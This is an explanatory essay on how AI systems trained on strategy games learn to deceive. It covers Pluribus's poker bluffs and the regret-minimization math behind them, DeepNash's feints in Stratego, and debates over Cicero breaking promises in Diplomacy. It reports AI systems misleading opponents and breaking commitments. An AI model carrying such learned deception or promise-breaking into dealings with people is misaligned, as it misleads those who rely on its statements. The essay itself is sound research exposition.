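# Deception and manipulation learned by AI systems trained on strategic games

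## What counts as deception in a game-playing machine

Computer programs that learn to win strategy games have also learned to mislead the people and programs they play against. Poker programs bluff, and programs for war games send troops toward places they will not attack. Programs for bargaining and diplomacy games have broken agreements and feigned interest in goods of little value to them. In most cases nobody instructed the programs to do this. They learned it because training rewarded winning, and misleading the other side helped them win.

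A poker bluff illustrates most of the difficulty in calling a game-playing program's behavior deception. Suppose a program holds poor cards and its two remaining opponents hold better ones. It makes a large bet, of the size that usually goes with a strong hand, and one opponent folds. It bets again, the other folds, and the program collects the pot without showing its cards. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University that beat professionals in 2019, bluffed in this way. The program made no false statement, and no programmer wrote a rule for fooling opponents. Philosophers also dispute whether such a program has beliefs, let alone a wish to create false ones in others. Still, both opponents folded better hands because they thought the program's cards were stronger than they were.

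### How the program comes to bet

Poker leaves room for deception because each player holds cards that affect the outcome and that opponents cannot see. Chess has no such hidden information, and a good chess move stays good however often a player makes it. The value of a poker bet, however, depends on how often the same player makes it with other cards, as Facebook (2019) explained when it announced Pluribus. Opponents will fold to every big bet from someone who never bluffs, while someone who always bluffs becomes predictable and loses a lot of money.

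Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a poker policy might raise three times in ten with a given hand after a given sequence of bets. The policy is often a neural network. Supervised learning adjusts it until its outputs match known correct answers, such as the moves strong players made in recorded games, so a policy trained on human games can pick up human bluffs by imitation. In reinforcement learning, the program acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely, without any correct answers to copy. In self-play, the program plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Pluribus started by playing at random against copies of itself and trained without human games.

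Poker between two players is also a zero-sum game, meaning whatever one player wins, the other loses. A natural target for training in such games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each option a third of the time. A player who sticks to the equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose in the long run, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee does not hold with three or more players, so Facebook's researchers judged their six-player program by its results against professionals.

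### Two definitions and a bluff

Many researchers do not define deception formally. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition.

*AI Deception*, a survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023; journal version 2024), defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. A system meets this definition if it shows a regular pattern of behaviour that would count as deceptive in a person, and if that pattern serves whatever its training rewarded. The definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals, although Park and colleagues think there are good arguments that some AI systems do, mainly because attributing beliefs and goals to them explains their behaviour so well.

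A poker bluff seems to meet two of the conditions for deception. It aims at winning the pot rather than at the truth, and it follows a pattern, because the program's policy bets weak hands at a steady rate. It is less clear what false belief the bluff creates, since an expert opponent knows that the program sometimes bluffs.

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, has an answer from economics. A move deceives, on Sobel's account, if the player could have made another move that would have left the observer with beliefs closer to the truth. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the program's hand is strong half the time and weak half the time, and that it bets every strong hand and one weak hand in three. An opponent who knows all this and sees a bet should put the chance of a strong hand at

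(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4.

If the program had checked (declined to bet), the opponent would have known that the hand was weak. After a bet, the opponent's belief is a mixture of the accurate belief that a check would have produced (one quarter) and certainty that the hand is strong (three quarters), which is wrong whenever the program is bluffing. Sobel's formal definition requires exactly this kind of mixture. The opponent's belief is correct over many hands, since three in four bets come from strong hands, but when the program is bluffing, the opponent gives the truth only one chance in four. Deception can therefore persist even when players fully understand each other's strategies, and it can be part of a Nash equilibrium.

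*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Francis Ward and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition, in which an agent deceives if it intentionally causes a false belief that it does not itself hold. Starace and colleagues set out a fuller version, in which the agent intentionally causes the target's decision, the target believes a false proposition, and the agent does not believe that proposition.

Ward and colleagues define "intentionally" and "believe" through behaviour, although both words seem to refer to minds. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed it to be false. It brings about an outcome intentionally if the outcome was its reason for choosing one policy over another. The counterfactual test is whether the other policy would have done just as well if the outcome had been guaranteed.

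Under these tests a poker program can have intentions. If the opponents had been certain to fold anyway, checking would have won the same pot, so the program bet to make them fold. The player who folded did what anyone would do against strong cards and would have called after seeing the real ones. In that thin sense, the player believed the hand was strong. The program did not believe this, because its policy takes its own cards as an input and would have played strong ones differently later in the hand. The bluff therefore counts as deception. It would not have counted if someone had called, because the caller would not have acted on a false belief. James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), makes the general point that "deceive" is a success verb, which means a failed bluff is only an attempt to deceive.

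### Diplomacy, and a promise that somebody drops

The behavioural and intent-based definitions agree about bluffing but differ about promises, which are central to the board game Diplomacy.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres. Each centre maintains one army or fleet for its owner, and the first power to own 18 centres wins. Before each round of moves, players talk privately and may tell one another anything they like. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect simultaneously. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so an attacker can push out a defender only with the support of other units. Early in the game, that support often has to come from another power. The rules don't bind players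 to their promises, and a player learns whether an ally kept one only when the orders are revealed.

This makes Diplomacy a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Its messages are cheap talk, meaning that players can send them freely and aren't bound by them. Such talk has no effect in a purely zero-sum contest between two players. Sobel discusses a model by Vincent Crawford in which a player announces "I am going to play UP" or "DOWN" before a game of this kind. At equilibrium the listener ignores the announcement, so it can't deceive them. When Crawford adds some players who take statements literally, lies can work. In Diplomacy, even a sophisticated player has reason to listen, because an ally's support is valuable and the ally may well be sincere.

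Suppose France tells England that it will keep its fleet out of the English Channel, and plans accordingly. Next turn France sees an opening and sails in. England's belief turned out false and France profited. By Ward's definition the promise was not deceptive, because France was acting on it when it made it. Under Park's behavioural definition, one change of mind is not deception either, because it is not systematic. But a program that replans every turn and gives past promises no weight will break them whenever something better turns up. Its partners will be wrong about it at a predictable rate, and it may win partly because of their mistakes. That pattern arguably meets Park's definition, even if every promise was sincere. Park and colleagues hold that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and upheld later, and they criticise failures of both kinds. Much of the dispute over Cicero,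 Meta's Diplomacy program, is about whether breaking a sincere promise should also be called deception.

Once France has decided to sail, England still holds the old belief but France no longer shares it. If France then repeated its promise, it would be lying. Silence is harder to classify because philosophers disagree about whether deception requires an act. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted letting someone continue in a false belief as deception "by omission", while others require the deceiver to do something.

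### Honest mistakes

If a program misreads the board and tells its ally that a province is safe, and the ally then loses it, Ward's definition does not count this as deception, because the program was acting on the same error. Park's definition also excludes the case, as long as the error is isolated and serves no purpose. Philosophers disagree about whether such mistakes can be deception. Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells a friend so. Some writers say that she deceived the friend by mistake, while many others say that she only misled him.

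The two definitions also differ on recurring mistakes. Park and colleagues count it as deception when language models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis, because training rewarded the models for predicting text and not for describing the world. Ward's definition excludes such a model if it consistently acts as though the misconception were true.

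Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that Park's broad definition, though useful for sorting risks, is too coarse to explain why a system did what it did. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses two coins, one to decide whether it "will" or "will not" trade on inside information and one to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, which looks like deceit, but nothing in the machine chose that output for its effect on anyone. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, adopt a version of Park's definition and add a scale for explaining such behavior. At the low end, misleading outputs are side effects of training. Placing a system at the high end requires evidence that it pursues an objective, represents misleading the other party as a way to advance that objective,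 and selected the output on that basis.

Poker bluffing withstands the coin-toss objection, and Shkolnikov uses it as a baseline because misrepresenting a hand raises expected winnings. A weak bet makes money because opponents hold a false belief about the hand. If everyone played with cards face up, opponents would call the bet, it would lose money, and training would eliminate it. Sobel similarly defines a bluff as a deceptive move that the player would not make if the other side knew the truth. Of Shi's requirements, the middle one is doubtful for a card-playing program, which may have learned only that a bet pays in a given spot, with no separate record that it pays by misleading somebody.

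### Bluffs, feints, lies and broken commitments

A bluff is a move that suggests a stronger or different position than the player has, but usage varies. In *Practice to deceive*, Horn finds no agreement among philosophers, legal scholars and specialists in business ethics about what bluffing is. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same title as Park's, applies the word to AI models that overstate their own abilities.

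A feint is a visible movement that draws an opponent's forces away from the real plan. Sobel describes a model of one by the economists Hendricks and McAfee. An attacker divides its forces between two fronts and knows which is worth more, while the defender sees only a noisy signal of the build-up. The attacker would like to put all its forces on the more valuable front and have the defender guard the other one, but a feint, unlike cheap talk, takes forces away from the real attack. At equilibrium, the attacker randomises how it divides its forces.

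Bets and troop movements are not lies, because they are not statements. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, argues that every reasonable definition of lying requires an insincere statement. For a machine, the equivalent is a statement that it internally represents as false and makes in order to be believed. A lie can turn out to be true, as when a prisoner in a story by Jean-Paul Sartre invents a hiding place for his comrade and the guards find the comrade there. True statements can also deceive. A deceptive game character that Starace and colleagues evaluated relied on misdirection, largely true statements in a misleading frame, 95.8% of the time, and checking its statements for falsehoods would have caught almost none of that.

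A broken commitment is a stated plan that the speaker's later moves do not follow, whether or not the plan was sincere. Anyone with a record of the messages and moves can count broken commitments. Lies are much harder to count, because that requires evidence of what the machine represented internally when it sent the message. Manipulation, the broadest of these terms, means steering another player's choices by misleading or exploiting them. It includes deception, but also tactics that require no false belief, such as provoking a hot-tempered neighbour into a rash attack.

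### If the rules allow it

Poker players have little reason to complain about a bluff, because they know bluffing is part of the game, chose to play, and bluff too. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* described Pluribus's bluffs as strategy rather than lying, which is correct as a matter of definition. Carson likewise holds that two hardened negotiators who each expect the other to misstate their limits are not lying, because neither vouches for the figures.

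The objection holds only where everyone involved understands that bluffing is part of the game. The central argument of *The Moral Poker Face*, a philosophical reply to László Mérő's defence of bluffing in everyday life, is that people in ordinary dealings do not know this. A training algorithm that makes profitable bets more likely has no term for whether the opponent agreed to face bluffs, so it would find the same tactic in any setting with the same payoffs. For this reason, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists bluffing among the risks of general-purpose AI wherever it is a good strategy for the goals that developers have set. Facebook named online auctions among the real-world problems for which its poker methods might matter.

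Starace and colleagues warn that deceptive techniques from games transfer directly to fraud and disinformation. That worry is reasonable for programs that converse with people, but a poker policy can only check, bet, call, raise or fold, so it is harmless outside the game. The training method of rewarding wins, hiding information and letting the program search is what transfers. A game's rules are also a weaker excuse for deception when the developer was aiming for honesty. Meta wanted Cicero to be largely honest with the people it talked to, so a lie from Cicero would mean that the training had missed its aim, even though Diplomacy allows lying.

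## Why winning at poker requires bluffing, and how self-play finds it

A poker player who never bluffs wins less than one who sometimes does. A game small enough to solve by hand shows how much bluffing adds to a player's winnings and how often a player should bluff.

### A betting game with two hands

Two players compete for a pot of 1. The bettor is equally likely to hold a winning hand or a losing hand, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can either bet 1 or check, in which case the better hand wins the pot. After a bet, the opponent can either fold and give up the pot or call by adding 1, in which case the better hand wins all 3.

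Very similar situations occur in real poker. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, give an example from the last round of five-card stud, where each player has four cards face up and one face down. The first player shows a five, a six, a seven and an eight, and the second shows a pair of kings. The first player wins with a straight if their hidden card is a four or a nine. Otherwise the kings win. Both players can work this out, but only the first player has seen that card.

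With a winning hand, the bettor should always bet, because checking earns 1, while betting earns 1 if the opponent folds and 2 if the opponent calls. With a losing hand, checking earns nothing, while a bluff earns 1 if the opponent folds and loses 1 if the opponent calls.

Ferguson and Ferguson call betting winners and checking losers the "honest strategy." An opponent who knows the bettor plays this way will fold to every bet, so the bettor collects the pot with winning hands and gets nothing with losing ones, an average of 0.5. If the bettor instead bets every hand, the opponent calls every time, and the bettor wins 2 half the time and loses 1 half the time, which also averages 0.5.

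To find the best rate in between, let b be the share of losing hands that the bettor bluffs. A bet then comes from a losing hand with probability b/(1 + b) and from a winning hand with probability 1/(1 + b). A call wins 2 against a loser and costs 1 against a winner, so on average it earns

(2b − 1) / (1 + b).

This is negative when b is below 1/2, so the opponent should fold, and positive when b is above 1/2, so the opponent should call. Against the best response, the bettor therefore earns 1/2 + b/2 when b is at most 1/2, and 1 − b/2 when b is higher. The bettor earns the most, 0.75 of the pot, at b = 1/2.

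Similar reasoning gives the opponent's calling rate. If the opponent calls with probability c, a bluff earns (1 − c) − c, or 1 − 2c, on average. Bluffing is therefore profitable if the opponent calls less than half the time and loses money if the opponent calls more often. Bluffs break even only when c = 1/2, which leaves the bettor no reason to change its bluffing rate. At the Nash equilibrium, the bettor bets every winner and bluffs half its losers, and the opponent calls half the time.

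Ferguson and Ferguson solve the game for other numbers too. If the bet is s times the pot and the bettor has a winning hand with probability P, the share of losing hands to bluff is

s/(1 + s) × P/(1 − P),

and the opponent should call with probability 1/(1 + s). The earlier example of a program that bluffs one weak hand in three is at equilibrium if its bet is half the pot. With a pot-sized bet and only a one-in-four chance of a winning hand, the bluffing rate falls to one in six, a figure that *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* also gives. The formula stops applying once winning hands are common enough. In the toy game, a bettor who has the winner at least two-thirds of the time can bet everything, and the opponent should always fold.

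The formula depends only on the pot, the bet and the chance of a winning hand. The rules of the toy game set all three, so they also set the bluffing rate. A bettor who cares only about chips and has no desire to deceive should still bluff with half their losing hands, and so should a program with no desires at all.

At equilibrium, the extra quarter of the pot comes from the winning hands, which earn 1.5 on average instead of 1 because the opponent can no longer safely fold to every bet. The bluffs themselves earn nothing on average, the same as checking, because the opponent calls exactly often enough to cancel their profit. Bluffing makes it hard for the opponent to tell whether a bet means a winning hand. The opponent never makes a mistake against the honest strategy, but half of its decisions against the equilibrium strategy turn out wrong once the cards are face up. Two-thirds of these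 mistakes are calls against a winning hand, and the rest are folds against a bluff.

For this to work, a bluff has to look the same as a bet on a strong hand. Ferguson and Ferguson warn against varying the size of the bet with the hand, because the opponent can then infer the hand. In games with more than two kinds of hand, it also matters which hands a player bluffs with. In John von Neumann's model of poker, one of the earliest, the bettor bluffs with the worst hands and checks the middling ones. A middling hand may win if nobody bets, and bluffing would waste that chance.

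### Counterfactual regret minimization

Algebra can solve a game with two hands and one bet, but even the two-player, fixed-bet form of Texas hold'em has nearly 10^18 situations, so a program needs another method to find how often to bluff. Most strong poker programs have used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*.

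"Regret" is how much more a player would have won by taking some other action while everyone else played as they did. CFR keeps a running total of regret for every action at every decision point. A decision point, or information set, groups all the situations that look the same to the player, such as every deal in which it holds the same cards and has seen the same bets. The toy game has three: the bettor with a winning hand, the bettor with a losing hand, and the opponent facing a bet.

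1. All regret totals start at zero, and the program chooses each action with equal probability.
2. The program works through the game with the current policies. At each decision point it calculates what each action would earn, and subtracts what the current policy earns there on average.
3. It multiplies this difference by the probability that the deal and the other players' choices lead to that point, and adds the result to the action's total.
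4. It sets a new policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to its total. Actions with negative totals get probability zero.
5. It repeats this many times and averages the policies from all the passes.

In symbols, the regret total for action a at decision point I after T passes is

R(I, a) = sum over t = 1, …, T of w_t(I) × [v_t(I, a) − v_t(I)].

Here v_t(I, a) is what action a would earn on pass t, v_t(I) is what the current policy earns, and w_t(I) is the probability weight from step 3. The weight leaves out the player's own choices, as if the player had deliberately steered toward that point. This is the "counterfactual" part of the name, and it lets the program learn about situations that its current policy avoids. The next policy comes from the regret-matching formula,

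probability of a at I = R⁺(I, a) / sum of R⁺(I, x) over all actions x,

where R⁺ equals R if R is positive and zero otherwise. If no total is positive, the program goes back to equal probabilities.

The table below shows the first seven passes of these steps on the toy game, with both players updating at the same time. The last two columns show the bettor's regret totals for a losing hand at the end of each pass.

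| Pass | Losing hands bluffed | Bets called | Total for bluffing | Total for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | all | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | none | all | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | none | 1/4 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | none | none | 0 | 0.25 |
| 6 | none | none | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2/3 | none | 0.67 | −0.08 |

On the first pass, the bettor plays at random and bets only half its winning hands, so half of all bets are bluffs. Calling pays well, so on the second pass the opponent calls every bet. Each bluff now loses 1, and by the third pass the bettor has stopped bluffing. The opponent then loses 1 every time it calls, so on the fourth pass it folds to three bets in four.

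Now the opponent is folding too often. A bluff on the fourth pass would have earned 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, while checking earned nothing. Since the bettor has a losing hand only half the time, the total for bluffing rises by half of 0.5, or 0.25. On the next two passes the opponent folds to every bet, and the total rises by 0.5 each time. By the seventh pass the total for bluffing is twice the total for checking, so the bettor bluffs with two losing hands in three. This change comes only from adding up what bluffs would have earned against an opponent who folded too much.

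The bluffing then makes calling profitable again, and the policies keep swinging. But their averages settle, and in the toy game they approach the equilibrium rate of one half for both bluffing and calling. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, say the most misunderstood point about CFR is that the average policy converges to an equilibrium, while the last policy does not necessarily do so.

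Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the average regret per pass shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of passes, so four times as many passes halve the worst-case error. They tested the method on a simplified version of two-player hold'em with about 1.65 trillion situations. After 200 million passes, the best possible opponent within that version could win less than 13 thousandths of a small bet per hand from their program. After 2 billion passes, that fell to 2.2 thousandths, compared with the 750 thousandths lost by a player who folds every hand. *GPU-CFR* (2026) makes the method 80 times faster on graphics processors.

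### What the theory guarantees with two players and with six

In a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash equilibrium that CFR approaches protects a player against any opponent. In the toy game, if the bettor bluffs with half of its losing hands, extra calls lose it as much on its bluffs as they gain it on its winning hands, so it earns 0.75 on average however often the opponent calls.

This safety also keeps the bettor from gaining anything from an opponent's bad habits. Against someone who folds to every bet, betting every hand would win the whole pot each time. But once the opponent noticed and started calling, the bettor would be back at 0.5.

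Much of this no longer holds with six players. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium in general games with three or more players, and having one might not help. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates why with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of these. If each player separately computes one and takes a place in it, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. Poker players at a full table face the same problem, since each can play a strategy from a different equilibrium.

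CFR also loses its guarantee of finding an equilibrium. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) reports that, in small three-player games, CFR came close to an equilibrium in Kuhn poker, which uses a handful of cards, but did not reach one in the slightly larger Leduc hold'em. Ganzfried (2020), in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, found that an older method, in which players respond to their opponents' average past play, got closer to equilibrium than CFR across a range of multiplayer games.

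CFR is still guaranteed to do as well, on average over training, as the best single fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, also proved that regret minimization removes any strategy that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do, and then any that becomes worse in the same way once those are gone. But very few actions in full Texas hold'em are bad in this sense, so the result gives almost no guidance on how often to bluff. Only matches could settle whether self-play would find a good bluffing rate for six players.

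### How Pluribus plays

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Pluribus, tested this in no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, shares five face-up cards with the table, and can bet any amount up to their whole stack in each of four betting rounds. Their earlier two-player program, Libratus, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017 after about 15 million core hours of computing, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). DeepStack, another two-player program from the same period, looked a limited distance ahead and estimated the value of each stopping point from what both players could believe about the hidden cards. Pluribus played at six-player tables, so a writer on AI deception who describes it winning at two-player poker has probably confused it with Libratus.

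On each pass of self-play, Pluribus's version of CFR simulated a hand, went back over one player's decisions, and calculated what the alternatives would have earned. It could do this because it had every player's policy and could work out how each would have responded. To keep the game manageable, Brown and Sandholm limited the program to between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision and had it treat similar hands alike, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight.

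The result was a "blueprint", a rough strategy for the whole game. It took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time, far less than other game-playing systems of that period needed. During self-play, the program dropped some of its early tactics, such as limping, which means entering a hand by matching the forced opening bet instead of raising. Most professionals also consider limping a mistake. But the program kept the "donk bet", which most professionals dislike, where a player who ended one round with a call opens the next with a bet. Self-play kept or dropped bluffs, like these other tactics, according to how much they earned.

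Human players had some influence on the program, although it never had human hands to copy. Portside's *Hold ’Em or Fold ’Em?*, a repost of a New York Times article, reports that the professional Darren Elias found holes in an early version, which bluffed too often. The researchers took suggestions from Elias and other players, then modified and retrained the program.

In a match, Pluribus normally follows the blueprint only in the first betting round. After that, it searches for a better strategy for its current situation. The search method used by chess programs, which look some moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position is, fails when players have hidden information. Brown and Sandholm explain why with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will pick each option a third of the time. Every choice then looks equally good, so the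 program may always play rock, and an opponent who notices this will switch to paper.

Pluribus avoids this by letting every player still in the hand choose among four strategies for playing on from the point where the search stops. One is the blueprint. The other three are versions of it that favor folding, calling or raising, each made by multiplying the probability of that action by five and then rescaling. An unbalanced strategy then does badly during the search. If Pluribus bet only its strong hands, for example, the simulated opponents could switch to folding more.

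The search also has to balance bluffs against strong bets. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describe how Pluribus keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of cards that each player, including itself, might hold. It calculates these from the point of view of an observer who has seen only the betting. It then works out what it would do with every hand it could have before acting on the one it has. Its opponents therefore face a mixture of strong hands and bluffs, as the opponent does in the toy game.

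Pluribus does not adjust to its opponents, so it plays the same strategy against someone who folds too often as against someone who calls too often. Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random in the right proportions, which people try to do but find very hard to do consistently.

### Results against professionals

Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in career winnings, took turns playing against Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method to remove much of the luck from the results. After this adjustment, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The big blind was a forced bet of $100 in chips, so Pluribus won just under $5 per hand.

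In a second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Elias and Chris Ferguson, a former world champion and co-author of *The Endgame in Poker*, played 5,000 hands each. Pluribus won an average of 32 units per hand (standard error 15). Elias lost an average of 40 (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20).

Both results are statistically significant on the one-sided test that the researchers chose, with p-values of 0.028 and 0.014. The size of the advantage is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97, which includes both a tie and a very large win. Facebook AI (2019) later added 5,000 hands played by Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker. He lost 5 units per hand, with a standard error of 10, which is too small a loss to distinguish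 from a tie. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus won at a lower rate than Libratus or DeepStack had in two-player games. The evidence that Pluribus could beat most elite professionals is fairly good, since it won in two experiments with different formats. But the matches tested its strategy as a whole, so they can't show how much of the profit came from bluffing.

*Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019) describes a hand in which Pluribus bluffed Loeliger. Pluribus held the ace and two of clubs, and the first three shared cards were a jack, a five and a king. It bet $800 into a pot of $800, and Loeliger called. The next card was a three, which left Pluribus with little more than a slim chance of a straight. It bet $2,400 into a pot of $2,400, and Loeliger called again. The last card, an eight, didn't improve Pluribus's hand, but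 it bet its remaining $6,550 into a pot of $7,200. Loeliger folded a pair of kings, which would have won.

Each bet was close to the size of the pot, so the toy game roughly matches Loeliger's situation. Calling the last bet would have cost $6,550 for a chance to win a pot of $20,300, so a call would have been profitable only if Pluribus was bluffing more than about 32% of the time. A good player can fold the best hand here without making a mistake, because the right choice depends on how often Pluribus would make the same bet with its other hands.

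Ferguson and Ferguson also extend their game to several rounds, assuming for simplicity that later cards do not change who is ahead. In their formulas for three pot-sized bets, the bettor starts with more than two bluffs for every winning hand. The bettor continues with about 53% of those bluffs after the first call and 40% of the remainder after the second. A bluff that lasts all three rounds, as this one did, is therefore a normal part of a balanced strategy, though most bluffs should end sooner.

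### Is a balanced bluff deception?

Brown told Hernandez that bluffing is "really about math," although people think it takes looking into another person's eyes. The way Pluribus works partly supports this view. It plans for every hand it could hold and does not factor in any opponent's habits, so it does not single out people who seem easy to fool.

But the bluffs still mislead opponents. Jason Les, one of the professionals, fell for the program's bluffs repeatedly and told Hernandez that playing it felt "very hopeless". Sandholm said that a poker player has to consider whether an adversary "is trying to deceive you". If a human adversary's bluff is an attempt to deceive, the same bet by Pluribus has the same effect and differs only in what produced it.

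Balance does not remove that effect either. A bettor in the toy game could announce its true strategy in advance and still earn 0.75, while the opponent got half of its decisions wrong. Most of the opponent's mistakes are calls against strong hands, where the bet was not misleading, but the opponent makes those calls only because other, identical-looking bets are bluffs.

A balanced bluff fits the behavioural definition of deception, even though it is not a lie. It is harder to say whether Pluribus represents misleading its opponents as a way to win. The blueprint only records which bets paid. The search is a better candidate, because it explicitly tracks what an observer could infer about Pluribus's cards and plans its bets accordingly. In that limited sense, the program represents other players' beliefs about its hand, but it has no separate category for bets that mislead. Until Pluribus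 acts, the search plans for its actual hand in the same way as for every other hand it could hold.

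## Feints, feigned interest and broken agreements in other trained agents

Poker hides so few cards that Pluribus could plan for every hand it might hold. Other strategy games hide far more information, or let players bargain and make agreements. Researchers have reported misleading play by agents in the board game Stratego, the video game StarCraft II, a bargaining task, and a version of Diplomacy without free conversation. The evidence is uneven, with tens of thousands of games for Diplomacy but only one news article for StarCraft II.

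### Stratego: weak pieces that move like strong ones

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a 10-by-10 board and then take turns moving one piece. Each player can see where the other's pieces are but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the one with the lower rank usually leaves the board. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it can capture the strongest piece, the 10, by attacking first. A player usually wins by capturing the other side's Flag.

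Players can infer something about a piece's rank from how it moves. An unknown piece that chases an 8 is probably a 9 or a 10, because a weaker piece would lose the battle. A player can therefore mislead an opponent by moving a weak piece like a strong one.

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned to mislead opponents in Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained by self-play, without any human games. Its neural network receives the positions of its own pieces, the public information about every piece on the board, and the last 40 moves. Training rewarded it for winning and gave no extra reward for misleading an opponent.

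Counterfactual regret minimization cannot store its running totals for a game as large as Stratego, where one player's pieces alone can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways. It also has to average its policies because they keep oscillating, and averaging neural networks over a whole training run takes a lot of memory or introduces errors. Perolat and colleagues instead used a rule they call Regularized Nash Dynamics, under which the latest policy settles without averaging.

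1. Pick a reference policy for each player, and change the rewards so that a player loses something for choosing an action more often than the reference does. If a player with policy π takes action a, and an opponent with policy ρ takes action b, the player's new reward is

   r(a, b) − η log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + η log[ρ(b)/ρ_ref(b)],

   where r is the original reward and η sets how strongly the reference pulls.

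2. Train on this changed game. Each action becomes more likely if it earns more than the policy's current average and less likely if it earns less:

   rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × [Q(a) − average Q],

   where Q(a) is the expected new reward for action a. The changed rewards stop the swinging, and the policies settle at a fixed point.

3. Use that fixed point as the next reference policy and repeat.

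The researchers illustrate the rule with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. With references that choose heads 99.9% of the time and η = 0.2, one player chooses heads about 90% of the time at the first fixed point and the other about 26%. Repeating the calculation gives about 47% and 39%, then about 48% and 50%. In small games like this one, the sequence provably reaches the equilibrium. In Stratego, a neural network only approximates each step, and nobody can measure how close the result is to equilibrium because finding the best possible opponent for DeepNash would take too much computation.

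Perolat and colleagues show three bluffs from DeepNash's games against people. In one game, it chased the opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a piece of rank 2. The opponent apparently took the Scout for the 10, led it next to their Spy, attacked with the Spy and lost it. The researchers call this a positive bluff, because it makes a piece look stronger than it is. A negative bluff makes a piece look weaker. In their example, DeepNash moved its real 10, and the opponent took the move for a bluff, attacked with an 8 and lost it.

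In the third bluff, DeepNash moved a Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player would normally move a Spy. This let DeepNash's 7 capture a 5 a few moves later, before the 5 could take the Scout and reveal that it was not a Spy.

Each of these examples is a single moment from one game. The researchers do not report how often DeepNash bluffs, and they say they use words such as "deception" because a human observer naturally would. Settling whether the behavior is systematic would require knowing how often DeepNash chases with a weak piece in positions where it would also chase with a strong one. There is stronger indirect evidence for systematic bluffing. A policy close to equilibrium should sometimes move weak pieces like strong ones, for the same reason that a good poker player has to bluff, and DeepNash did choose its moves at random from calculated probabilities.

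DeepNash also consistently treated an opponent's ignorance as valuable. In one position it gave zero probability to capturing a 6 with its 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another it had lost a 7 and an 8 but estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, because it knew where most of the opponent's strong pieces were and had revealed none of its own. But DeepNash has no separate model of what an opponent believes and does not search ahead. Its network only receives a record of what each player has revealed. So there is less reason than with Pluribus to think that it represents other players' beliefs when it misleads them.

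DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Stratego site Gravon in April 2022, which placed it third on the site. Later evidence makes this look less impressive. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for repeated habits. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. Although Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, the championship results support their view that DeepNash was strong but below the top human level.

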